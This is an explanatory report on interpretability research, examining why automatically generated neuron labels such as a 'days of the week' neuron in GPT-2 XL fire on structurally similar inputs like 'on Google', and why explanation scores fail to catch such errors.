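# Shared grammatical templates as a cause of spurious neuron activations in language models

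## Neurons, their explanations and three kinds of match

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Interpretability research studies what happens inside such networks. One of its oldest methods labels each neuron, the smallest working part of the network, with a short phrase describing the inputs that activate it. These labels can be wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" may respond not only to "on Wednesday" but also to "on Google", which has the same grammatical structure but contains no day. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports this case in an audit of machine-written labels. It is the only direct report of the pattern, and it does not measure how common the pattern is. There is much more indirect evidence, but assessing either kind requires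 knowing what a neuron computes and where its label comes from.

### What a neuron computes

Most language models today are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, processes each token separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, call the first part sequence-mixing and the second state-mixing. Both parts add their output to a running sum at each token, called the residual stream.

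A neuron, as the word is used here, is one hidden unit in the feed-forward part. It multiplies each number in the token's vector by a weight learned in training, adds up the products together with a constant, and puts the total through a nonlinear function. In the original transformer that function replaces every negative total with zero:

a = max(0, x · k + b)

Here x is the vector at one token, k the neuron's list of weights, b the constant and a the activation. A neuron produces one activation at every token and "fires" when a is above zero. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) treats k as a key that matches some pattern in the input. Each key is paired with a fixed vector v, and the layer's output is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. The original transformer had 2,048 neurons in a layer. GPT-2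 XL, the OpenAI model that the early labelling work focused on, has 6,400 in each of its 48 layers.

Newer models use a gated variant, in which the activation is the product of two weighted sums, one of them passed through a smooth function called SiLU. Activations can then be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) still uses "neuron" to mean the unit that outputs a single number, so the older and newer studies are about the same kind of object.

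Although the formula mentions only one token, a neuron can respond to a phrase because attention brings in information from earlier tokens. At each token, attention computes a query vector and compares it with a vector from every token up to that point, while a mask excludes later tokens. (The vectors it is compared with are also called keys, but they are unrelated to the neuron's k.) The comparisons become weights, and attention adds a weighted sum of information from those tokens to the current one. The vector that a feed-forward layer receives at "Google" in "on Google" can therefore carry the fact that the previous word was "on", along with the general subject of the sentence. Geva and colleagues rely on this when they compute separate activations for "I", "I love" and "I love dogs", each measured at the last token.

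An invented neuron shows how such a sum can produce the puzzling behaviour. Suppose that three numbers in the vector record whether the previous word is "on", whether the current word is a proper name, and whether it is a day of the week (1 for yes, 0 for no). Let the neuron's weights be 2, 1 and 0.5, and its constant −2. At "Wednesday" in "on Wednesday" the total is 1.5. At "Google" in "on Google" it is 1, so the neuron fires there too, a little less strongly. At "Thursday" in "Thursday is busy" the total is −0.5, so the activation is zero. Someone who saw only this neuron's strongest responses would see only days of the week. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, few of them so easy to interpret, but the arithmetic is the same. Several partial matches can add up to make a neuron fire without the match that its label mentions.

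### How a neuron gets its label

People wrote the early labels by hand. Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text and retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most. Graduate students then wrote down every pattern they found in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, so a single phrase may not be enough to describe a neuron. They also sorted the patterns into "shallow" ones, such as a recurring word sequence, and "semantic" ones, such as a recurring topic. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers, and semantic patterns became more common above them. A purely grammatical pattern doesn't clearly fit either category, because phrases can share a grammatical structure without sharing words or a topic.

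People cannot label hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to label all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL, and published the labels. Most later work on automatic labels builds on theirs, so the details of their procedure matter.

*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the OpenAI team's method for explaining neurons. The team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation at every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts containing its highest single activations, called the top-activating examples. GPT-4 acted as the explainer: it received these excerpts as a list of tokens with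 their activations and wrote a short description, called the explanation, of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token in excerpts the explainer had not seen.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

score = cov(a, s) / (σₐ σₛ)

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how far the two sets of numbers vary together, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. A score of 1 means the predictions follow the real activations exactly, up to a change of scale and starting point, and a score near 0 means the explanation did not help predict them. According to Huang and colleagues, the team computed the score on ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The team also had a more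 demanding score, described in Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024). It replaces the real activations in the running model with the simulated ones and measures how much the model's predictions change. Because this took a lot of computation, the team mostly used the correlation, having found that it tracked the more demanding score reasonably well.

The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly even on the measure that needs less compute, as OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with a score of at least 0.8, a group that Huang and colleagues put at about 1,700. When Lee and colleagues repeated the original procedure on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as explainer and the weaker GPT-3.5 as simulator, they got an average score of 0.12. OpenAI also warned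 that a high-scoring explanation could fail on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism behind it. A label can therefore be wrong whether its score is high or low, but a high-scoring one is more likely to mislead because people have a reason to trust it.

The tools have improved since. Tigges and colleagues have AI agents run experiments on a neuron of a recent Qwen model before describing it. A separate judge model, given only the description, can distinguish passages on which the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents can also write text that makes a neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens. The result is still a phrase in ordinary language and a score for how well it predicts the neuron's activations on a chosen sample.

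Researchers also label units other than neurons. Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity, and for some years this led much of the field to study units learned by a second network instead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to learn such units. An SAE rewrites a vector of activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero on any given input, from which it can approximately rebuild the original vector. Each entry in the list is an SAE feature. Features have activations and top-activating examples, as neurons do, and researchers label them in much the same way, so the same mistake is possible. Several groups went back to neurons in 2026. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list poorly fitting automatic explanations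 among the reasons the field had left them.

### Word, template and category

To explain what a label got wrong, we need to describe what "on Wednesday" and "on Google" have in common, which is their syntactic template. A phrase's syntactic template is the sequence of its words' parts of speech, which are grammatical classes such as noun, verb, adjective and preposition. Both phrases have the template preposition plus proper noun, which many other phrases share. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) uses longer templates to build "syntax twins", such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". Their meanings are unrelated, but both follow the template determiner, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, determiner, noun. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reserves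 the term "syntactic template" for sequences that occur frequently in a body of text, but this report uses it for any sequence of parts of speech.

Two inputs can then match in three ways. A lexical match is a shared word. A structural match is a shared template, whatever the words mean. A semantic match is a shared meaning or category of meaning, whatever the wording or grammar. Short phrases set against "on Wednesday" show how the three combine:

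| Phrase | Lexical match ("on") | Structural match (preposition + proper noun) | Semantic match (a day of the week) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on Friday" | yes | yes | yes |
| "on Facebook" | yes | yes | no |
| "at Google" | no | yes | no |
| "on arrival" | yes | no | no |
| "Thursday is busy" | no | no | yes |

If a neuron's top-activating examples all look like "on Friday", they fit three accounts of the neuron equally well, and an explainer given only these examples will probably choose the one about meaning. A response to "on Facebook" counts against that account but doesn't distinguish the other two, because the phrase shares both a word and a template with "on Wednesday". The invented neuron above fires on "on Google" but would not fire on "at Google", where its total is −1, so it depends on the word "on" rather than the general template. Only phrases like the third and fourth in the table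 can distinguish the word account from the template account.

Some pairs are designed to keep one kind of match and break another. Shaib and colleagues start from "Where is Paris located?" and produce "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is meant to keep the template but destroy the meaning. "Can you tell me where to find Paris?" keeps the meaning but changes the template.

Sequences of part-of-speech tags only approximate syntax. Acevedo and colleagues give the example of "I ate the mango with a spoon", which has the same tags as "I liked the twist in the plot" but a different structure, because "with a spoon" belongs to the eating and "in the plot" belongs to the twist. The team used tags anyway because software identifies them more reliably than full sentence structure. A manual check of samples suggested that, in practice, each of their templates mostly corresponded to a single structure.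 Whether two phrases match also depends on how detailed the tags are. "On arrival" fails to match "on Wednesday" only because the tags in the table distinguish proper nouns from common ones. Grammar is also never entirely separate from meaning. English uses "on" with days and websites but "in" with months, so even the preposition gives information about the noun that follows. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that syntax and semantics are difficult to separate completely in practice.

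### Spurious by the standard of the label

An explanation is useful for testing only if it separates inputs that should make the neuron fire from those that should not. Huang and colleagues do this by treating an explanation as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" stands for "2000", "2001", "2002", "2003" and every other way of referring to those years, though an experiment can use only a finite sample of them. On a given collection of test inputs, the explanation is correct if the neuron's activation is above zero on all the strings in the set and on no others.

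An explanation can fail in two ways. A missed activation occurs when the neuron does not fire on an input that the explanation covers, such as "2001" in the example. A spurious activation occurs when the neuron fires on an input outside the explanation, such as "pizza". Huang and colleagues call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error. Readers who think of any unwanted firing as a false positive may expect the reverse, but the labels describe errors in the explanation, which falsely predicts firing in the first case and silence in the second.

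For the same reason, calling an activation "spurious" doesn't mean the neuron is faulty. The neuron processes "on Google" with the same weights it uses for every other input. If we replaced the label "days of the week" with "names of days and websites after 'on'", the activation would no longer be spurious, although the model would be unchanged. The activation might still be a fault if it pushed the model towards a worse prediction, but showing that would require separate evidence of the neuron's effects. The term is also narrower than "spurious correlation" as Shaib and colleagues use it, which refers to a model's learned association between a template and a subject area, an association that sometimes overrides what a prompt means.

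The evidence repeatedly uses two experimental tools, minimal pairs and interventions. A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in one controlled respect. Arora and colleagues use "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is", to find the neurons involved in grammatical number. Such pairs show what a neuron responds to. To test whether that response affects the output, researchers use an intervention, in which they change the activation while the model runs and observe the result. The simplest intervention, ablation, removes the neuron's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Huang and colleagues use a subtler one, the interchange intervention, which copies an activation from one input to another. They take a neuron's value from the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and insert it while the model processes "The year after 2023 is". If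 that neuron supplies the year, the model should now answer 2001.

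## The audit that found a "days of the week" neuron firing on "on Google"

Huang and colleagues audited neuron explanations in two ways, with interchange interventions and in an observational mode that leaves the model untouched. The weekday case comes from the observational mode, in which they ran sentences through GPT-2 XL and checked whether each neuron fired where its explanation predicted. They sampled 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. Those 1,700 are the top 0.6% of the model's neurons by score, so the audit tested the explanations that people had most reason to trust.

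### Test sentences from two directions

An experiment can use only some of the strings that an explanation covers, so Huang and colleagues call the choice of sample an important experimental detail. Deciding which strings an explanation covers can also take some interpretation. For instance, the researchers had to decide that "between 2000 and 2003" includes both end years.

To look for missed activations, the team asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation, and then for a sentence containing each one. For "words expressing appreciation, importance, or overlooking", its list included "grateful", "neglect" and "crucial" (twice). The team instructed it to avoid starting a sentence with the listed word, but 3 of the 20 sentences published for this explanation do, including "Treasure the moments you spend with your loved ones". This matters for weekdays because a weekday at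 the start of a sentence has no preposition before it.

To look for spurious activations, the team searched a large corpus for words and phrases on which the neuron fires, kept the surrounding sentences, and asked GPT-3.5 which of the words fit the neuron's label. In the published example of this prompt, the label is "color-related words", and GPT-3.5 picked "green", "brown", "silver", "white" and "blue" from a list of 20. The other 15 include "long", "narrow", "big" and "small", which are adjectives like the colours, but also "grandchildren", "opened" and "phoenix", so shared grammar could explain at most part of the list.

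Without this search, the weekday case would probably have gone unnoticed. Someone looking by hand for counterexamples to a "days of the week" label would think of months, holidays or words like "yesterday", and would have little reason to try website names.

The team checked the generated sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. Most mistakes involved labels about spelling, which GPT-3.5 handles badly because it has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For those labels, the team used a simple pattern-matching program to determine what belonged. They also discarded ambiguous sentences, which are a real problem with labels of this kind. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both. Whether a firing on "pasta"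 is spurious depends on the reading. The weekday label is much less ambiguous, since no reasonable reading of it includes Google.

### The label as predictor

Precision and recall are standard measures of how well a predictor does, but their meaning depends on what is doing the predicting. In this audit it is the explanation. Let L be the test strings that fit the label and F the test strings on which the neuron fires. Then

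precision = |L ∩ F| / |L|

recall = |L ∩ F| / |F|

where the bars count members and L ∩ F is the set of strings that are in both. Precision is the share of label-fitting strings that make the neuron fire, so missed activations lower it. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that the label covers, so spurious activations lower it. If a string has several tokens, the neuron's highest activation on any of them counts.

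Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) instead treat the neuron as the predictor in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, a search for neurons that respond to more than 100 properties of text. For them, a neuron that fires on weekdays and much else has high recall and low precision. By the definitions above, "days of the week" would have high precision and low recall as an explanation of the same neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a later comparison of scoring methods, uses the same convention as Huang and colleagues, so adding wrong labels to a perfect match in its simulations lowers precision by 0.5 and leaves recall unchanged.

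Precision averaged 0.64 over the 300 explanations, meaning that a neuron fired, on average, on about 64% of the examples that fit its label. Recall averaged 0.50, so about half of a neuron's firings were on examples that didn't fit. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged 0.56. The labels still carried information, since pairing them with randomly chosen neurons gave an F1 score of 0.00.

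Recall depends on which firings the corpus search returned and how many of them entered the test, so a recall of 0.50 does not mean that half of a neuron's firings in ordinary text are spurious. The test also counts any activation above zero, however weak. OpenAI had claimed only that these explanations account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", and a label could meet that claim while failing on weaker firings. This is a fair defence of the labels as descriptions of a neuron's strongest firings. It helps less if someone wants to use the neuron as a sign that a concept is present, because they then need to know what else could make it fire.

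Within the sample, explanations with higher scores did not tend to perform better in the audit. The correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1, which Huang and colleagues attribute partly to how few excerpts are used to calculate each score. However, all 300 explanations scored between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation over such a narrow range is little evidence of whether an explanation scoring 0.9 is better than one scoring 0.2.

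The team also tested groups of neurons with similar explanations, fitting a weighted sum of their activations to predict whether a string belonged to the labelled concept. The F1 score rose from 0.60 with one neuron to 0.73 with 16. For randomly selected neurons, it rose from 0.29 to 0.69, so the labels gave almost no advantage with 16 neurons. Huang and colleagues suggest that the first few neurons already include most of the relevant ones. Another possibility is that information about a category such as weekdays is spread so widely through a layer that almost any 16 neurons carry some of it.

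Labels about the form of words, such as their spelling, had higher precision than the rest (0.78 against 0.62). One explanation is that these neurons respond to something closer to spelling than to meaning. But some of the gap could arise because a program can check spelling exactly, while examples of a vague concept may be poor. "Form" here does not mean grammar, so the figures don't measure how well a label like "a name after 'on'" would have done.

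### Weekdays, websites and the word "on"

Huang and colleagues describe the central case in two sentences of an appendix. The neuron is explained as "days of the week", but it also fires consistently on internet platforms such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the preposition "on". The weekdays it fails to fire on are ones that do not follow "on".

The neuron fires on "on Google" but not on a bare weekday such as "Thursday", so an accurate description has to give the preposition, or the kind of phrase it begins, a role separate from weekdays. Changing the label to "weekdays and websites" would account for "on Google" but wrongly predict that the neuron fires on a bare "Thursday". Narrowing it to "weekdays after 'on'" would fix that error but wrongly rule out "on Google".

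The pattern could still be a coincidence. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that respond to a particular two-word expression, such as "prime factors", but not to either word in other contexts. They found many, but the same neurons also fired on a large variety of unrelated word sequences. The weekday neuron could be similar, with "on Wednesday" and "on Google" being two of many unrelated sequences that activate it. This is less likely because both begin with "on", but ruling it out would require a sample of the neuron's other firings.

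### How the arithmetic produces both errors

In the invented neuron described earlier, "on" had twice the weight of a proper noun. The two errors can also occur with a smaller gap. For example, another invented neuron could have a constant of −1.5 and add 1.0 if the previous word is "on", 0.8 if the current word is a proper noun, and another 0.4 if that noun is a weekday.

| Input | "on" before it | Proper noun | Weekday | Total with the constant | Activation |
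|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on Wednesday" | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "on Google" | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| "Thursday" alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 |
| "Google" alone | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| "on arrival" | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |

Weekdays again produce the highest activations, so they can fill the whole list of top-activating examples. But being a weekday contributes only 0.4 of the 2.2 total for "on Wednesday" before the constant is subtracted. In a corpus where "on" comes before other names more often than before weekdays, most of this neuron's firings would not match its label.

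Every example in such a list would also contain the word "on", so the explainer could have mentioned it. The list's format makes that less likely, because the high number appears beside "Wednesday", where the neuron fires, while the number beside "on" may well be zero. Labels can still include grammatical context. *NeuronScope* (2026), which presents a method for explaining neurons with several AI agents, describes a neuron that fires on "is", "be" and "it" in particular grammatical constructions.

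The exact weights are unimportant. Write p for the contribution of "on", n for that of a proper noun, d for the extra contribution of a weekday, and t for the total that the neuron must exceed to fire (1.5 in the example). Firing on "on Google" requires p + n > t. Silence on a bare "Thursday" requires n + d ≤ t. Each condition alone is compatible with a neuron in which the weekday counts for more than the preposition. Put together they give

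n + d ≤ t < n + p

and therefore d < p. In a neuron that adds up its evidence like this, then, the two errors together imply that "on" counts for more than the weekday does. Weekdays still head the ranking as long as d is above zero. The threshold matters too: with the weights in the table, any t from 1.2 up to, but not including, 1.8 produces both errors. A higher threshold would leave a neuron that fires only on weekdays after "on", and a lower one would let bare weekdays through.

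Real neurons have the parts needed for such a sum. Gurnee and colleagues explain how a neuron can detect "social security" by combining information from an attention head that the previous token was "social" with the current token, "security". They also expected such neurons to have large input weights and large negative constants, so that one matching word would not be enough. They found that pattern mainly in the early layers of the seven models they studied, which ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This makes the invented neuron's mechanism plausible, although nobody has published the weekday neuron's weights.

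As with the earlier invented neuron, only a phrase like "at Google" could show whether the 1.0 depends on the word "on" or would occur with any preposition. Huang and colleagues mention no preposition except "on" in their description. They present the case as an example of shared linguistic structure, which their evidence allows, but a shared word would explain it equally well.

### A second look at the published examples

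The main text of the audit also gives example sentences for a neuron with the label "days of the week", next to examples for other neurons. Three rows are worth comparing:

| Explanation | Fires as predicted | Missed activation | Spurious activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| days of the week | "every Wednesday evening", in a sentence about a music class | "Thursday", as the first word of a sentence about groceries | a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence |
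| the word "most" and words related to comparison | "most people", in a sentence about a lottery | "most talented", in praise of an artist | a sentence about two sides' obvious hostility |
| color-related words | "shades of violet", in a description of the sky | "shades of magenta", in a description of a garden | a sentence about a woman who opened a bakery |

The weekday row only partly fits the appendix. The missed "Thursday" fits, because it has no "on" before it. But "Wednesday" follows "every" in the sentence that counts as a correct firing, and the Philadelphia sentence has no "on" at all. The row gives no number for the neuron, and several neurons can share a label, so it may concern a different one. If it is the same neuron, "on" cannot be strictly necessary. "Every Wednesday evening" and "on Wednesday" share a grammatical role, saying when something happens, while "Thursday" is the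 subject of its sentence. A neuron sensitive to that role might fire on the first two and miss the third, and "on Google" would fit as a phrase that says where something happens. The Philadelphia sentence would remain unexplained. This is a guess from a handful of sentences, but the relevant structure could be a word's role in the sentence rather than the preposition before it.

Grammar may also matter for "most". The word limits a noun in "most people" and strengthens an adjective in "most talented", and the neuron fired only in the first sentence. But for the colour neuron, "shades of violet" and "shades of magenta" have the same template and both name colours, yet only "violet" counts as a correct firing, possibly because GPT-2 XL splits "magenta" into two tokens, "mag" and "enta". Neurons can therefore miss an example for reasons other than grammar or meaning, and a sentence or two per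 neuron is too little to tell these reasons apart.

### "Minor" and "major"

Huang and colleagues examined 100 explanations with spurious activations by hand and found at least 6 in which the neuron fired on the opposite of what the explanation described. For example, a neuron whose explanation was about the word "below" fired on "above", and one whose explanation was about continuation fired on "ended".

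They examined one such neuron, whose explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". They wrote 18 pairs of sentences, one with a word for something small and one with its opposite, such as "The pandemic had a negligible impact on the economy" and the same sentence with "drastic". They recorded the neuron's activation at the contrasting words. If the explanation were accurate, the neuron would not fire on the second word of each pair. Instead, the activations were high, with about the same distribution for "big or major" as for "small or minor", so the objection that the audit counts trivial activations does not apply here.

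Fourteen of the 18 pairs change only one adjective and its article. The other four change more, so they show the contrast less cleanly. In one, a play's "unremarkable plot twist that didn't surprise the audience" becomes a dramatic one that did.

The "minor" neuron may fire on "major" because of shared meaning as well as shared structure. Both words are adjectives that fill the same place in the same sentence, but both also describe how large or important something is, so a neuron that responded to magnitude in either direction would fire on both. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron "faceted" if it fires on different things with a shared meaning, as a cutlery neuron might fire on knives, forks and spoons. They reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that fire on unrelated things, such as dice and poetry. If the "minor" neuron responds to magnitude, it is faceted and its label describes only half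 of the concept.

The 18 pairs don't distinguish between these readings, because each replacement keeps both the grammar and the subject of size or importance. Two other kinds of sentence could. "The pandemic had a regional impact on the economy" keeps an adjective in the same place but doesn't describe size, so it should activate a purely structural neuron but not a magnitude neuron. "The impact shrank" expresses size through a verb, so it should activate only a magnitude neuron. Until someone runs such a test, magnitude seems the better guess. "Negligible" and "drastic" share an obvious meaning, unlike "Wednesday" and "Google", and a purely grammatical explanation would require the neuron to respond to adjectives in general. Its top-activating examples would then be words for small things either by chance or because such words raised the activation slightly, as weekdays do in the invented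 neuron.

### How often it happens

Huang and colleagues do not report how often shared grammar causes spurious activations. They found 6 antonym cases among 100 explanations, which would put the true share somewhere between 2% and 13% if those explanations were a fair sample of those with spurious activations. For shared grammar, they describe one neuron, without reporting its activations or the number of sentences they tried. They refer to "neurons" in the plural when they introduce the pattern, but give no second example.

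Most of the spurious activations, however, were on inputs that were unrelated to the label but formed coherent concepts of their own, as one would expect if a single neuron helps represent several things. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that individual neurons may not be the best unit for understanding a language model.

A weekday label can go wrong in this way too. Arora and colleagues studied how a much newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, adds two numbers. One of the neurons involved has an automatic label for its positive activations that begins "References to days of the week". On addition problems that mentioned no weekdays, the neuron's estimated contribution to the answer tended to be larger when the sum ended in 6. When a problem with such a sum was compared with one whose sum ended in a different digit, the estimate was higher for the first about 81% of the time, where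 chance would give 50%. The neuron's negative activations have a separate label about years, and they distinguish sums ending in 7 from the others almost perfectly, at 99%. The mismatch between the label and the neuron's activity here involves numbers rather than a grammatical template.

The audit covers one model of 1.5 billion parameters and one labelling method. Huang and colleagues caution against applying their results directly to other architectures.

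A low count of structural cases would not be conclusive even within GPT-2 XL, because the count depends on what the person sorting the errors is looking for. Antonyms are easy to spot in a list of words, but a shared template often shows only in the surrounding sentence. In a bare list, "Google" and "Facebook" look like a coherent concept unrelated to weekdays, so they would go into the largest group of errors. Only the preposition before them shows the connection. Some of the errors in that group could therefore be structural, and to find out, someone would have to go back to the sentences and change the words around each firing one at a time.

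## Why explanation scores miss a template, and which tests catch it

Every label in the audit had an explanation score of at least 0.8, including a weekday label that fails on both "on Google" and a bare "Thursday". A label can score well and still fail the audit because the two use different test sentences. Huang and colleagues looked for inputs on which a label might fail, whereas the score comes from a small sample that seldom includes such inputs.

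### Ten excerpts and a rare phrase

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, so its precision is 0.50. The five top excerpts behind OpenAI's score contain "2000", where the label predicts correctly, so the mistake can lower the score only if "2001" turns up in one of the five random excerpts. If a share n of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance of that is

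1 − (1 − n)⁵

which is close to 5n when n is small. The label will therefore usually get a perfect score. The audit's own test would expose the mistake, because the team drew examples from the label itself and about half of them would contain "2001".

Huang and colleagues make this argument about missed activations, but it also applies to spurious ones. Suppose a platform name after "on" appears in 0.1% of excerpts, or about 60 of the 60,000 that OpenAI ran through GPT-2 XL. A random sample of five excerpts has a 0.5% chance of including at least one such excerpt, and a sample of fifty has a 4.9% chance. The sample needs 693 excerpts for the chance to exceed 50%.

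Even a counterexample that gets into the sample may barely change the score. The invented neuron has an activation of 0.7 at "Wednesday" in "on Wednesday" and 0.3 at "Google" in "on Google". Suppose the sample has ten 64-token excerpts, in which each of the five top excerpts contains "on Wednesday" once, one random excerpt contains "on Google", and the activation is zero at every other token. A simulator that applies the weekday label perfectly will predict every "Wednesday" and miss "Google", for a score of 0.98. If the neuron fired as strongly on "Google" as on "Wednesday", the score would be 0.91. Replacing "on Google" with a bare "Thursday" would also give 0.91, because the simulator would predict a firing that doesn't happen. A neuron with any of these scores would have qualified for the audit.

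The phrase could also appear among the top excerpts. If platform names after "on" caused 20% of a neuron's firings, and those firings were as strong as the ones on weekdays, five top excerpts would include at least one platform 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). OpenAI used separate top excerpts to write a label and to score it, so the chance of a platform appearing in at least one of the two sets would be 89%. An explainer might still ignore one "Google" among four weekdays, but a label's omission of platforms is more likely to go unnoticed if the firings on platforms are rarer or weaker than those on weekdays. If platforms caused only 2% of equally strong firings, five top excerpts would include one less than 10% of the time. The invented neuron fires more weakly on platforms, so their frequency hardly matters as long as the corpus contains enough weekdays after "on".

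### The same neuron in different corpora

The choice of corpus matters as well as the number of excerpts. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found that a neuron in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, can appear to encode one simple concept when it in fact encodes something much more complex. The same illusion arises for linear combinations of activations, so studying several neurons together does not avoid it.

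Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal vectors and partly to common corpora covering only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. A pattern that holds in one corpus may therefore not describe the neuron in general.

This could easily affect the "on" neuron. The most common names after "on" may be weekdays, by far, in a corpus of news reports, but platforms in a corpus of marketing advice. An explainer could label the neuron "days of the week" from the first corpus and "websites" from the second, and each label could score well on more text of the same kind. Repeating the procedure on a second corpus is an easy way to notice this.

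More recent scores are unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much an SAE feature's score depends on choices unrelated to the feature. They aimed for about 250 features in each experiment, from SAEs trained on two language models. They varied the corpus, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer model and the wording of the explanation, one at a time. For the simulation score, which is the correlation OpenAI used, the random draw of examples accounted for 59% of the variance on the smaller model, Pythia-160M, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%.

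The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, and the explanations kept similar wording even when their scores differed, so neither is a good warning sign. Some variation between corpora may be legitimate, because a feature can be specific to one kind of text, but van der Ben and colleagues found poor agreement even between the Pile and C4, two collections of general web text. They measured whether scores are consistent, not whether the explanations are correct, but a user who gets a high score from one draw has little assurance that the next would give the same result.

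### Scores that barely respond to a wrong label

A larger sample helps only if the score falls when the label is wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which compares scoring methods, includes two checks for this. The missing labels test randomly deletes half of the inputs that a correct label covers. The extra labels test randomly adds inputs until the label covers twice as many. A reliable score should fall in both cases. To pass, it had to fall for more than 90% of neurons, both in experiments on vision and language models and in calculations for idealised neurons. Only 5 of the 18 scoring methods passed, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score that Huang and colleagues used.

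Correlation failed, however, when the researchers computed it as OpenAI does, on a mix of top-activating and random inputs. With 25 of each, the extra labels lowered the score for only 60% of the real neurons and 44% of the idealised ones. With evenly sampled inputs, the figure was almost 100% for both. The mix contains so many strongly activating inputs that there are few on which an overly broad label would make a false prediction. The researchers believe this is why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels that OpenAI's procedure had rated highly.

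They also tested the scoring methods on neurons whose correct label is known, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They scored each method on how well it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score. Ordinary correlation averaged 0.88, and the top-and-random version averaged 0.66.

The research group EleutherAI describes a feature, similar to the "on" neuron, that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. According to EleutherAI, simulation scoring is biased towards recall, which favours the broad label. The weekday label is both too broad and too narrow, because it covers a bare "Thursday" but leaves out "on Google".

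The top-and-random correlation did better on the missing labels test, where it fell for 88% of the real neurons and all of the idealised ones. But it may still miss a label that leaves out "on Google". The test deletes labels at random, so about half of the strongest firings lose their label and the predictions go badly wrong. When a shared template causes the problem, the firings outside the label may all be weak. The strongest firings then keep their label, and the score is unlikely to fall much.

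### High scores without an explanation

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how well simple rules could do using only how a program had assembled the test items. The clearest case is fuzzing, in which a language model receives an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. Chen took 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 features of GPT-2 small from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their explanations.

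In these runs, passages where the feature did not fire had an average of 3.6 marks, compared with 1.9 where it fired. The program used different rules for the two groups. A rule that only counted marks, and was given the number in the non-firing passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two groups, so guessing gives 0.5.) The language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. On 500 further features, another counting rule, which was not given the number in advance, reached 0.902, while the language models reached 0.844.

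Chen also examined 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons that OpenAI had labelled. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five top-activating excerpts first. A rule that predicts an activation of 1 throughout those five excerpts and 0 everywhere else had an average correlation of 0.227 with the real activations. GPT-4's predictions from the explanations had an average correlation of 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this rule, because it never saw the order of the file. But the comparison shows how high a simulator can score by recognising which excerpts activate the neuron strongly, without identifying which word in them makes it fire.

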